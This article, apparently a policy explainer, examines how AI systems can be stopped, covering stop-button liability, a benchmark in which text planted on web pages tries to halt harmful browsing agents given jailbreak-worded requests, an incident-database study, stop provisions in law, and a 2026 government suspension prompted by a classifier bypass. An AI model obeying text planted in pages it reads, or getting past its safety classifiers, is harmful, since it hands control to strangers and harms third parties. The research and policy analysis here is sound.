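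London's railway byelaws avoid this by fining only people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Likewise, the wholesaler would pay for honest mistakes and recover its losses from people who pressed as a prank or a threat. It could enforce this rule more easily than an escalator owner could, because the gateway records whose code triggered each stop. Perez notes that existing AI laws leave liability for a wrongful stop unresolved, so the wholesaler would have to put the rule in its contracts.

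### Halting an agent from outside

Most affected people have no button or code for stopping the system, but the dairy's owner has her own website, which the wholesaler's agent reads before it orders. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is doing something harmful. In their benchmark, KILLBENCH, the person trying to stop the agent can't reach the model, its instructions or the computers it runs on.

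The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including collecting personal data, harassment and scanning websites for weaknesses. They worded the requests to get past the models' safety training, since an agent that refuses at the start reveals nothing about the stop. They used four kinds of agent:

- an ordinary agent that reads text
- an agent whose standing instructions told it to ignore any attempt to halt it
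- an agent that also reads images
- an agent whose model had lost its safety training.

The first three kinds ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and the fourth on a modified Qwen model. The stop text always appeared on the second page the agent visited. In each run, the agent refused before it saw the text, halted as soon as it read it, halted after doing part of the task, or never halted.

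To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers leave out runs in which the agent had already refused. For example, if 40 agents in 100 refuse at the start and 30 halt on reading the text, the raw halt rate is 30 per cent. But only 60 agents read the text, so the halt rate among them is 50 per cent.

None of the texts worked reliably. Whether an agent halted depended strongly on the model and partly on chance. Lee and colleagues also gave agents 250 legitimate tasks, and every kind of stop text they tried disrupted some of them. Their halt rates are upper limits for real use, because a real agent may never visit the page or may remove the text before the model reads it.

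A more obedient model wouldn't solve the problem, because if the wholesaler's agent halted for text on any website, one supplier could stop it from buying from the others. This is a realistic risk, since some of the models Biyani and colleagues tested stopped for planted requests. Affected people need a way to reach the gateway, which can check who they are, instead of relying on the model to stop when they ask.

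Outsiders can also refuse to deal with the agent. The dairy could block the wholesaler's account, much as Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. Perez warns that being able to block a program doesn't establish a legal right to do so. When LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying its pages, hiQ obtained a court order against the block. LinkedIn won on the basis of its user agreement more than five years after the dispute began, and a small dairy could hardly afford such a long legal fight.

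### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez's incident study, which found no stop in about 80 per cent of cases, also gives some idea of who stops AI systems. The incidents come from the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified them, and Perez left out those in which AI was incidental to the harm.

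The models recorded what stopped each system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had set beforehand, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. If a company withdrew a product after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop.

Something stopped the system in 241 of the 1,213 incidents:

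| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

People outside a company or agency have their best chance of stopping its system in court, but courts stopped only about 3 per cent of the 1,213 systems. In one of these cases, an Italian court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's method of ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change.

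In the other 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 of them, and these are the closest parallel to Davis station. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to order it or nobody had built the technology.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
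|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Sometimes a harmful system keeps running because no one has the authority to stop it. A typical example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and racial bias for years, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. In other cases, the system lacks the necessary technology. A security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall because it had no adequate way to detect the hazard in time.

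Incidents involving agents followed the same pattern as those involving physical harm. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Systems that acted with little supervision were nevertheless stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems that only produced outputs for people to use.

These figures have several weaknesses. The database is less likely to include cases where a stop prevented harm, so the 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often stops are absent in general. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the answer in five.

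The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms. Perez counted these cases as missing authority, although no reliable technology can screen all such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that limitation would count many of them as missing technology. The result for physical harms depends much less on this classification, and it supports giving people a manual control where an agent operates equipment.

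### Who may order a stop in law

Only three of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's October 2026 survey contain binding provisions aimed at stopping an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The table compares the European and Korean provisions with two American bills that have not become law. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system, usually the operator.

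| Provision | Who may order or carry out a stop | On what ground | Role of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system | The Act doesn't specify one | No power over the stop button |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must suspend its own use | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | No power to require suspension |
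| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | They may complain, and the authority must take the complaint into account |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | No power to order a stop |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | No power to order a stop |
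| California's PAUSE Act (bill) | The chatbot pauses automatically, and the operator's reviewer decides what follows | A user twice expresses a credible crisis within 72 hours | The user's own words trigger the pause |

The European provisions don't fit together well. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build in a mechanism for stopping it, but no public authority may use that mechanism. Under Article 79, an authority can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Under Article 26, the deployer judges the risk using the provider's instructions.

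A European harmed by an AI system's decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Perez thinks this suits someone contesting a loan or a grade, who wants a new decision and doesn't need to halt the model. It doesn't suit the nurse, who wants the substitutions to stop before another resident falls ill. If she complained to the authority, she would have to allege a breach of the Act, not just show evidence of harm.

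Perez proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. The nurse isn't a deployer, because she works for a care home that only buys food from the wholesaler. Extending the rule to people like her would give her a right to an answer, but not control of the agent.

Korea's law allows a request on a ground that doesn't depend on the company's opinion, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. But any central agency may make the request, and none has the job of preparing for one. Perez doubts that the arrangement would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law is clearer about duties. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agencies can also require suspension.

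The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access and shut a system down. The Secretary could order these measures only after an incident. A petition for reconsideration would be due within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have to answer it within five days, but it would not suspend the order. In California, the governor has so far only requested expert advice on emergency shutoffs, which does not give anyone the power to stop a system.

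The PAUSE Act comes closest to giving affected people a way to stop the system themselves. Under the Act, a companion chatbot would have stopped replying after a user's second sign of crisis, and a human moderator would have reviewed the conversation. But the moderator would have worked for the operator, so the user could have started the pause but not influenced when it ended.

One American law does let affected people compel a company to remove particular content. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person who appears in an intimate image published without consent can demand its removal without going to court. The platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person doesn't have to prove that the platform's whole system is dangerous. The dairy's power to pause its own orders would work the same way, and such a power is easier to give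 people without a hearing first because its scope is narrow.

### A government stop in June 2026

The US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, without relying on an AI law. Its ban on foreign nationals covered even those who worked for Anthropic. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model.

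The government cited a method of bypassing these safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It didn't publish the order either, so what the public knows of its wording comes from Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic knew its model best but lost business while the model was unavailable. The government could consider dangers to people who weren't Anthropic's customers, but it didn't disclose its reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a narrower order would have been enough. As far as the public record shows, neither the users who lost access nor the people who might have been harmed by misuse had a formal say.

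The restart was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method, the government checked it, and access returned in stages, though no statute required any of these steps.

Perez proposes rules for emergency orders that would address several of these faults. An order would have to name the activity it stops, give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, set the conditions for resuming and say who can certify that the operator has met them. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was needed, and affected people could get a prompt review. Under these rules, the government would have had to explain in June why blocking the known method was not enough, and users abroad could have challenged the order that cut them off for 19 days.
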